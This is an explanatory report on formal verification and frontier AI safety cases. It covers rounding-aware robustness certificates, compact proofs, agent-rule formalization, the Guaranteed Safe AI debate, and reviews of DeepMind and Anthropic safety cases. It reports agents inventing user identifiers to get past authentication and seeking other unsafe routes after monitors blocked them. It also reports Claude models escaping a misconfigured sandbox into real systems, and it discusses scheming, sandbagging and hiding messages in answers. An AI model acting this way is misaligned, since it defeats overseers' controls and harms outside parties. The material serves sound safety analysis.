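Murray measured how much rounding matters and then built a method that allows for it. The method starts with the margin m, which is the winning label's score minus a rival's. It also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If m is greater than L × ε for every rival, no allowed change can make a rival win. Murray's version also subtracts two limits on rounding error:

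m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ covers the original input, and E₂ covers every altered input within the distance. Suppose the margin is 5, L is 10 and ε is 0.3. Without rounding, the check passes with 2 to spare, so with rounding it passes only if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 2.

Murray first tested an existing certifier that uses exact arithmetic and whose code other researchers had formally verified. For three ordinary image networks, its certificates could be false, but only for changes to an image of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. For changes of normal size, a search found no false certificates. Murray then altered the networks' weights in a way that barely affected their accuracy, and the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary test images. The new certifier did not certify any of these images.

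Rounding is therefore probably a small part of the danger for a network that the developer trained itself. It could be a much larger part for a network downloaded from a stranger, so a reviewer should ask where the weights came from.

The next table shows how much allowing for rounding weakens the results. The percentages are shares of all test cases. For the last column, Murray tightened the rounding limits by running the network in double precision before deployment.

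| Test data | Correct labels | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 71.9% | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.7% | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

With measurements, results worsen by little more than one percentage point at most, except for CIFAR-10. The HIGGS network shows that a certificate of robustness doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It has certificates for 81.6% of the test cases, but only 62.0% of the test cases are both certified and correct, so about a fifth have a certificate for a wrong answer.

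For small networks in single precision, Murray's method removes most of the doubt about rounding, with modest drawbacks. It assumes that the hardware follows the standard rules, and it doesn't cover processors that merge several operations into one. It certifies nothing in a 16-bit format, and large language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer. There is also some doubt about the tool because, although Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified. Most of the bugs around verified distributed systems were in unverified code of this kind.

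### Turning an explanation into an accuracy bound

Robustness proofs deal with one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They drew on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's learned numbers to work out how it reaches its answers.

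"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. But each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64.

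Gross and colleagues found that the networks use a simple mechanism. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check combinations of only three numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and cover the rest with a general argument. Gross and colleagues call such a shortened proof compact.

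Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is a record of running that calculation on a particular network. A mistaken explanation therefore can't produce a false bound, only a weak one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Proven accuracy (average) | Calculation steps |
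|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without one refinement in handling errors | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times fewer steps than trying every input and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by another 25 percentage points. More faithful explanations of the network tended to give better bounds for proofs of the same length.

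The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Some parts of a network don't fit any explanation and look like noise. Since nobody knows how the noise in one part combines with the noise in another, the proof has to use the worst case. Suppose 100 parts can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 10.

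Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a similar effect in deeper networks. When they replaced precise limits with simple ranges inside some layers, their results changed by about 6 for a four-layer network and by almost 800 for a six-layer network. Frontier models have many more layers, so approximation errors could make a bound worthless long before the proof reached the output.

In a safety case, a compact proof rules out the possibility that testers missed a large group of inputs on which the network fails, but it doesn't identify the inputs that might still fail. With a bound of 95.3%, nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs could give wrong answers, and an attacker would look for those. The requirement gap is unusually small here because everyone agrees on what "the largest number" means.

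### Proofs about explanations of language models

Compact proofs could also help researchers choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups whose accounts of the same network both seemed valid but contradicted each other. If each account led to a proof, researchers could prefer the one that gave a better bound in fewer steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs promising. They judge the methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, so their comparison doesn't settle whether the proofs can work for large models.

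*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) applied formal verification to explanations of real language models. A model's neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a stand-in network that imitates part of the model using a short list of active features, each with a label that people can read. A safety auditor might block a request if the features indicate that it is about growing a pathogen.

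Ladner and Althoff first measured whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They used stand-ins for five open models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, and Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. A GPT-2 stand-in was the least stable. At its worst layer, only about 8 of the 20 strongest features stayed in the top 20 after a synonym replaced one word, and about 2 did after another model rephrased the whole sentence. A different type of GPT-2 stand-in kept about 16 after the synonym swap and about 11 after the rephrasing.

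They then proved limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the part of the model it imitates. They took the model's internal states for many rewordings of a sentence and built a set H that contains all of these states and everything between them. The verifier looks for the smallest δ for which it can prove that:

for every h in H, ‖part(h) − stand-in(h)‖ ≤ δ

Here the distance is the largest difference in any single value. In the first layer of GPT-2, the proven δ for one stand-in was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model itself. The proven limits were higher in later layers. Loose proofs don't fully explain this, because a direct search for bad cases also found larger differences there.

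Retraining one GPT-2 stand-in to make it easier to verify reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym.

A small δ would remove the concern that some rewording in the set makes the stand-in misrepresent that part of the model. If a search finds a large difference, that is a defeater for any safety case that relies on reading the features. But even a stand-in with a small δ may have no feature for the danger in question, so the auditor would not see it.

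The proofs also treat each layer separately. They can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if every state one layer can produce lies inside the set verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also verified some stand-ins for the other models, but their main proofs are about GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is far smaller than a frontier model.

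### Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning

A developer can also verify what an AI agent plans to do with its tools, instead of verifying the network itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, check and enforce safe plans. A checker needs each rule in a formal language, and developers increasingly use language models to translate the rules from plain language.

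The translations are often well formed but wrong in meaning. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid descriptions of planning problems 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its descriptions matched the meaning of the original text. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so these figures probably overstate the problem today. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

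Suppose a company's rule is that an agent must get approval before each payment, and a model translates this into a well-formed formula that means "no payment happens before an approval". A plan to get one approval and then make a hundred payments satisfies the formula. The checker will correctly report this, but its proof doesn't show that the formula expresses the company's rule.

Some translation tools ask the user about ambiguous phrases or break a long rule into shorter ones. Both methods reduce errors without eliminating them. A developer could also have people write example plans, including some that break the rule, and check that the formula rejects those. An example with one approval and two payments would have exposed the faulty translation.

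Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main findings in their survey the lowest grade of certainty, and each finding rests on only one or two studies in a narrow field. When they repeated their search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies and ten relevant older ones they had missed. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a different agent would fail, but the types of failure they describe are worth looking for.

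### From safe actions to safe tasks

Some developers draw every step that an agent may take as a diagram, which a tool can check before the agent runs. One such tool, AgentProof, checked 18 workflows and found that 55% broke a rule about human approval. A successful check shows that the diagram has no path that skips human approval. This method doesn't cover agents that choose each step as they go, as most deployed agents do. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds.

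For agents that plan as they go, a monitor can check each action just before it happens. In one study of customer-service tasks, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check, or found another unsafe route after the monitor blocked the first. A proof that the monitor always blocks a listed action would still leave doubt about these other routes.

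Another system, Agent-C, steers the agent to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different tasks and rules, so they don't show how well Agent-C would have done where the monitors failed. The 100% figure also measures compliance with the rules as written, so an agent could score 100% while following the faulty rule about payments.

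## The dispute over guarantees that hold only in a model of the world

A monitor can block the actions on its list, but an agent may cause harm with an action that nobody listed. To judge such an action, a checker has to predict the action's effects on the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers build such checkers for powerful AI systems, an approach they called Guaranteed Safe AI. Critics objected that its guarantees would hold only in a mathematical model. Supporters replied that a model can be wrong in many details and still support a guarantee about the real world.

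### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings respond to what it does. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to work out the effects of each of the AI's outputs, checks them against the specification, and produces a proof that others can audit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by some of the proposal's supporters, explains that the AI never acts on the world directly and that its outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier.

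Suppose an AI manages an electrical grid. The world model would describe how power flows through the lines, and the specification might limit each line to its rated load. The verifier would check every switching plan before it took effect. It would not need to examine the AI that wrote the plan. Supporters of the proposal largely agree with their critics that nobody can verify the weights of a large model. Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, would make the AI supply a proof with each plan, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

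The proposal grades guarantees by strength. Ordinary testing finds unsafe behaviour but does not establish limits on what could happen in untested conditions. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier gives an estimate and a proof that the estimate would become correct if the calculation ran long enough. The current estimate may still be wrong, because the calculation may not yet have covered a rare kind of failure. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier proves a bound, for example that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1%.

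Even a proved bound is guaranteed only if the world model is accurate. A 10% chance that the model is wrong would raise the worst-case chance of overheating from 1% to about 11%.

### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson, whose essay the supporters quote at length, argues that any proof will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but no proof that it would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

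Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need data about the world's initial state. A verifier would need a detailed description of a person's body to predict what a new virus would do to them. Another problem is confirming that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. The supporters suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, but the guarantee would then also depend on the hardware being sound.

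Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, which about a million developers use to test programs with random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that a world model does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time asking directly which harms are possible and why.

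The talk uses biology to show how hard that can be. Omohundro and Max Tegmark had suggested that DNA synthesis machines should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and called it a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists haven't identified about 40% of the RNA in the human body, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

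Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. Machine learning will remain better than explicit programs at some tasks, so people will keep using it and have to deal with its risks. Building only tools that answer questions would not help much either, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

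A smaller objection in the talk, that proofs that ignore rounding are irrelevant to real networks, is too strong. In Murray's experiments, rounding mattered little for ordinary image networks and much more for networks altered to exploit it.

### Sound without being exact

The supporters' main reply is that a world model only has to be a sound over-approximation. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The model can also leave probabilities open. Instead of a single probability distribution, it can contain a set of them, D, and the verifier then proves that:

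P(harm) ≤ ε for every distribution P in D

The guarantee holds in reality if the true distribution is in D. The model can also give a range for anything nobody has measured, which answers part of Dickson's point about starting conditions.

But ranges can grow. If the uncertainty about a temperature doubles every day, an error of a tenth of a degree becomes more than 100 degrees after ten days, and the model no longer rules anything out. The supporters accept this limit and recommend the approach for well-understood fields that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

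In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can also be informative enough to use. A model that allows everything to happen is sound, but a verifier can't use it to prove that anything is safe. Widening a model makes it more likely to include what really happens, but also makes safety harder to prove.

The problem appears in one of the supporters' own examples, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, so this simplification works well for its purpose. But the supporters acknowledge that nobody has proved a limit on the simplification's error, so it isn't known to be an over-approximation.

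Their virus example is more ambitious. They argue that a verifier doesn't have to simulate a human body, because a virus must enter a cell before it can infect anyone. The verifier could instead pair every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is safe. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, a kind of false alarm that a sound model can cause.

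This greatly reduces the biology that the verifier needs, but checking one viral protein at a time isn't sound, because some viruses, such as herpes simplex, need several proteins working together to enter a cell. A broader check could flag any protein that binds to human cells, but the supporters point out that this would also catch many useful drugs. They describe the whole scheme as too hard for current capabilities, so it shows what a sound model of biology might look like but isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

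### What could show that a model covers the world

Evidence that a model covers the world has to come from outside the proof, and how good it can be depends on the field.

Physics sometimes limits what a model has to cover. A model of a power grid doesn't have to predict how much electricity customers will use, because it can allow any demand from zero up to the most that their connections can carry. Engineers have good reason to trust this limit because they understand the cables. Nothing similar limits what someone might do after reading a message from an AI.

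Measurements can also support a model, but they can't easily support very strong claims. If a temperature stays below 50 degrees on 3,000 days in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that the daily chance of reaching 50 degrees is below one in a thousand. To show that the chance is below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million days, or 82,000 years. This reasoning assumes that future days will be like past ones, and a capable AI searching for weaknesses could make future days very different.

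Krentsel and colleagues suggest a way to gather such evidence with fewer resources, in which developers check a simple model against a more realistic one, and the more realistic model against the real system. This can reveal where the simple model is wrong, but only under the conditions the comparisons cover.

A developer can also change the world to fit the model. A fuse prevents the current from staying above a certain level, so the model can leave out whatever might cause a larger one. Omohundro says the DNA proposal should work this way. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else, which requires no model of the human body. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence, or someone could join approved fragments in another laboratory, but these are narrower problems than predicting the effects of arbitrary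 DNA.

Developers must then check that the barrier works. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models attempted hacking exercises. In three runs, the models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and got into the real systems of three organisations, although they had been told they had no internet access. The models treated those systems as part of the exercise. Trying to open an outside connection before the tests could have shown that the isolation assumption was false.

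An assumption like this is easy to test once someone has written it down. Supporters reasonably argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world and that theirs at least makes them explicit, but they can't list an assumption that nobody has thought of.

### Short guarantees and monitors

Supporters also propose guarantees for limited periods. If the verifier can't approve the AI's next period of operation in time, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. One design pairs an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier checks only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If not, the backup takes over.

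A backup controller makes the verifier's job much easier, because the verifier has to check only a short way ahead. Someone must still establish which states the backup can recover from, and that takes a model too. The design suits a power grid better than an agent with access to secrets, because grid operators can often reverse a bad decision, while no backup controller can make a published password secret again.

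Risk also adds up over many short periods. A bound of one in a million per hour allows a risk of up to about 0.9% over the 8,760 hours in a year. If a safety case limits the yearly risk to one in ten million, the hourly bound has to be about one in 90 billion.

A monitor can check for signs that the model no longer fits the world and trigger the switch to a safe mode. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but calls it "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. This objection fails because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of the conditions. If a proof assumes that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, a thermometer can show, before any harm occurs, that the assumption has failed.

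But a monitor has to measure the right thing. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors built from the same model may share its omissions. For example, engineers who never considered humidity probably won't have installed a humidity sensor. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend adding independent measurements. A monitor also needs enough time to act, which it may not have if an AI can cause irreversible harm in seconds.

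### When people are part of the world

A capable AI might hide a harmful message in an answer that meets its specification. If there are 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice among them can carry ten bits. The supporters propose accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the sole correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit.

One commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another suggests that the scheme assumes people are safe from manipulation if they receive fewer than a certain number of bits, and adds that nobody knows the number. An AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer, unless the developer controls for that. The solution works best for problems with one right answer, such as finding the shortest route, but most requests to write an email or design a product have more than one.

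Supporters of guarantees based on a world model acknowledge that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify what is safe. They say the same of problems that depend on the actions of individual people. These two categories include much of what people use frontier models for.

### Whether anyone could certify the gaps closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in open and changing systems nobody can generally certify that the model gap or the requirement gap is closed. They consider two ways to certify that the model gap is closed. Engineers could write a complete description of the world and prove the program safe in it, but that description would be another model, and they would have to show that it was complete. They could instead test the program in the world, but some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to create, and others don't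 exist yet. Deploying the program may also create new conditions, because people change their behaviour in response.

The requirement gap has a similar problem. People cannot judge every possible behaviour in advance. Developers could train a program to predict those judgements, but even if it matched every judgement so far, it might be wrong about the next.

They allow exceptions where both the world and the requirement have fixed limits. Suppose people only want a circuit to add any two 8-bit numbers and discard the overflow. There are 65,536 pairs of inputs, and logic determines the right output for each. Both gaps can be closed for that property, but not for the circuit's speed or its behaviour at high temperatures.

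A sound model can cover causes that it doesn't list, so this argument doesn't refute the supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI. The payments database in earlier examples relied on a model in which the drive may lose any combination of unflushed writes. That model covers a power cut, a loose cable, and any unidentified cause that has the same effect. It doesn't cover a drive that returns the wrong record without losing any writes. Engineers therefore need a complete list of effects, which is usually shorter than a list of causes, but they still can't prove that it is complete.

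People can have good reasons to believe that a model of the world is accurate even if nobody can certify it. A safety case needs only enough confidence for the decision, not the complete certainty that certification would provide. For example, tests on thousands of drives might justify 99% confidence in the model.

### Falsehoods that are true enough

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin to discuss imperfect models. They use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a deliberately inaccurate description that is "true enough" for a decision and makes something important easier to see. They distinguish it from a useful assumption, which people accept so that they can continue reasoning and which may turn out to be true.

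The model of the drive is arguably a felicitous falsehood. No real drive loses every possible combination of writes, but assuming that one might makes clear what the database has to survive, and it errs on the safe side. The three springs in the table-tennis simulation are also false, but they could make the simulated ball either easier or harder to control than the real one. That uncertainty is acceptable for a game but would not be for a surgical robot.

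Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the idea on a fictional robotics company that wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. They examined four simplifications from Google DeepMind's safety case, including the assumption that an AI's ability to act unnoticed is like a human's. None of the four qualified as a felicitous falsehood. Three lacked adequate evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. The trial was small and run by people who helped develop the method, but it shows that reviewers can use the idea to reject a simplification as well as to excuse one.

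How accurate a model must be also depends on the decision. The team couldn't make a convincing case for using the agent as first planned, so it considered instead whether the company should pay for better controls and more evidence. A rough model may be adequate for that decision but far too weak to justify letting the agent write code for robots that work beside people. Reviewers of a partial proof should therefore ask in which direction the model is wrong and whether the error could be large enough to change the decision.

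### What the two sides still disagree about

Some of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson thought the advocates were promising failure rates of zero and wrote that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. The advocates reply that they never promised 100% safety and that a proved bound of 1% is also a guarantee. One commenter who works on the approach sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and therefore suggests that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer.

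With the wording settled, both sides accept that proofs hold only relative to a model, that large networks are out of reach of verification, and that verified software is valuable. They disagree about whether people can build sound and useful models for the fields that matter soon enough. Working examples would do more to settle this empirical question than further argument. In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds asks for a demonstration project and calls the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter replies that the proposal was then less than a year old and that several funded projects were under way.

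They also disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in those fields. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to frontier AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary. The advocates answer that secure infrastructure would limit the damage from any hostile AI or person. Both points can be right. A proof that protects a water supply from hackers would be worth having, but would add almost nothing to a safety case about whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

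### What cheap proofs have changed

In early 2025 the supporters admitted that formal verification took a great deal of labour, and hoped that AI would change this. They noted that automated provers had improved from 26% to 63% in a year on a benchmark of competition mathematics. By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. Objections about the labour of writing proofs, and the worry that AI would give serious help only once it was superintelligent, are now much weaker.

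Dickson, however, had expected AI to help with proofs and thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. Machine-written proofs haven't removed those difficulties. Krentsel and colleagues write that a sound proof about the wrong requirement or model "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". An AI that helps write the model may also introduce a false assumption, such as that the real software has a feature it lacks, and a proof checker would accept it.

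Supporters want AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while people remain able to check the whole model. Researchers can also have AI systems translate a requirement into formal language several times and test whether the versions are logically equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error, but versions that agree may all repeat the same misunderstanding.

Checking models and specifications will therefore take up a growing share of the work. Suppose a proof used to take 18 weeks, and people then spent two weeks reviewing the model and specification. If AI cuts the proof to one working day, the review grows from 10% of the project to about 91%. A developer that shortened the review to keep up with the faster proofs would be cutting time from the part of the argument that most needs attention.

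Making proofs easier to produce helps with one part of the fidelity problem. Engineers have often left things out of a model because including them would have made the proof too laborious. They may now be able to include more, and to redo the proof whenever a driver or a component changes. For example, the library proofs cover only single-threaded programs, a known omission that a later proof might remove. But an easier proof of the same theorem would not have revealed the problem with the 2005 proof about Wi-Fi security, which left out the installation of keys. Apparently nobody realised for twelve years that this omission mattered.

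## What outside reviewers made of frontier AI safety cases

The safety cases that companies have published for frontier models rest on tests, staff surveys and monitoring, not on proofs. They are still relevant to partial verification because both involve reasoning from a stand-in to the deployed system. An artificial sabotage task stands in for sabotage inside a company, much as a model of a drive stands in for the drive. Outside reviewers have examined several of these cases closely, and many of their objections concern the step from the stand-in to the real system. Those objections would also apply to a proof about the same stand-in.

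### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which means having relevant information about itself and its surroundings and being able to use it. DeepMind then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both. Showing that it lacks either would be enough, and the argument doesn't require establishing the model's aims.

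DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, and expected this to hold for immediate successors within four months. It also listed weaknesses in its own case. For example, an AI may act too fast for its overseers, and the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy.

In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues published an outside review of the case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield, one of its creators, was a co-author. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developers' bias.

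The reviewers used two past accidents to challenge the first half of DeepMind's argument, which was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to a privileged system and the ordinary checks failed, with no stealth involved.

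CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at a billion dollars, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

### Moderate support in the tests, weak support in deployment

For the second half of the argument, two reviewers applied the idea behind confirmation measures to the test results, but gave their ratings in words. In their judgment, the tests moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave the same two ratings for situational awareness.

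Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too early. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

Another possibility is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. DeepMind acknowledged this but gave no argument that ruled it out. A model with the awareness that the tests are meant to detect might also understand why it should hide it, so the tests are least reliable when the danger is greatest. A proof that a network could not perform a task on any input would remove this doubt, because it would hold whether or not the network was sandbagging.

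Barrett and colleagues published no likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The overlap alone could have produced a very misleading figure. Nine independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 38, but if all nine repeated the same test, the combined ratio would still be 1.5.

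The two reviewers found that the exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its results were not directly useful. Using words instead of numbers was reasonable, but a board can't tell whether "weak" means a ratio of 1.1 or 2, and nobody knows whether two other reviewers would have chosen the same word.

They also did not state an overall level of confidence in the case, because in Assurance 2.0 that step comes only after the developers have dealt with the defeaters. DeepMind's case still had open defeaters, including some DeepMind had raised itself, and it had neither estimated the risk they posed nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The review therefore shows that the argument was incomplete, but it does not estimate how likely Gemini 2.5 Pro was to cause severe harm.

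### One component out of eleven

The reviewers also lacked a system model, which describes what the case covers and where people will use the system. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind's claim was about the language model alone or also about its tools, memory and surrounding software. "Internal deployment" could have meant use only within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without this information, they could only estimate how much harm an error might do, and so how strong the evidence needed to be.

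The reviewers built their own model of the system with eleven components, including the software that assembles the language model's instructions, the memory, the access to tools, the monitors, and the people who assign and approve the work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components could supply abilities it lacks, for instance if the memory kept what the language model had learned about its surroundings in earlier sessions.

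An invented example shows how much this could limit a proof. Suppose reviewers are 80% confident that a deployed system lacks some dangerous ability. If the system does have it, the ability is equally likely to be present in the language model alone or to arise only when the model is combined with tools and memory. Tests detect the ability four times out of five when it is present in what is being tested, and they never give false positives. A proof that the language model lacks the ability succeeds whenever that is true.

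| Favourable evidence | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the language model | 1.7 | 87% |
| Proof about the language model | 2 | 89% |
| Tests of the whole system | 5 | 95% |

The proof is better than tests of the same component, but imperfect tests of the whole system are better still.

DeepMind clarified what its top-level claim meant before the review began, and had a chance to comment on a draft. It doesn't appear to have published a reply. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised the case's clear structure and the decision to release the tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

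### A survey of sixteen employees

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

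METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

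Five of the 16 employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic asked only those five what they had meant. This could have pressured them to lower their estimates, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

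The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. The survey stated that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately, because its own trials of AI coding tools had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

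The argument also had problems that better survey answers would not have fixed. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also pointed out that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, for example if models did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

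METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

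METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared private information that made the risk look lower, but METR still needed the outside evidence. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

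In March METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", found several subclaims weak, and said that several weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident.

A company has no evidence from months of public use when it first decides whether to release a model, or when it uses a model only internally. A developer that needs later experience to make up for a weak argument has already taken the risk that the argument was supposed to assess.

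### A factor just under two

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its internal research significantly faster. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that the company also said it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

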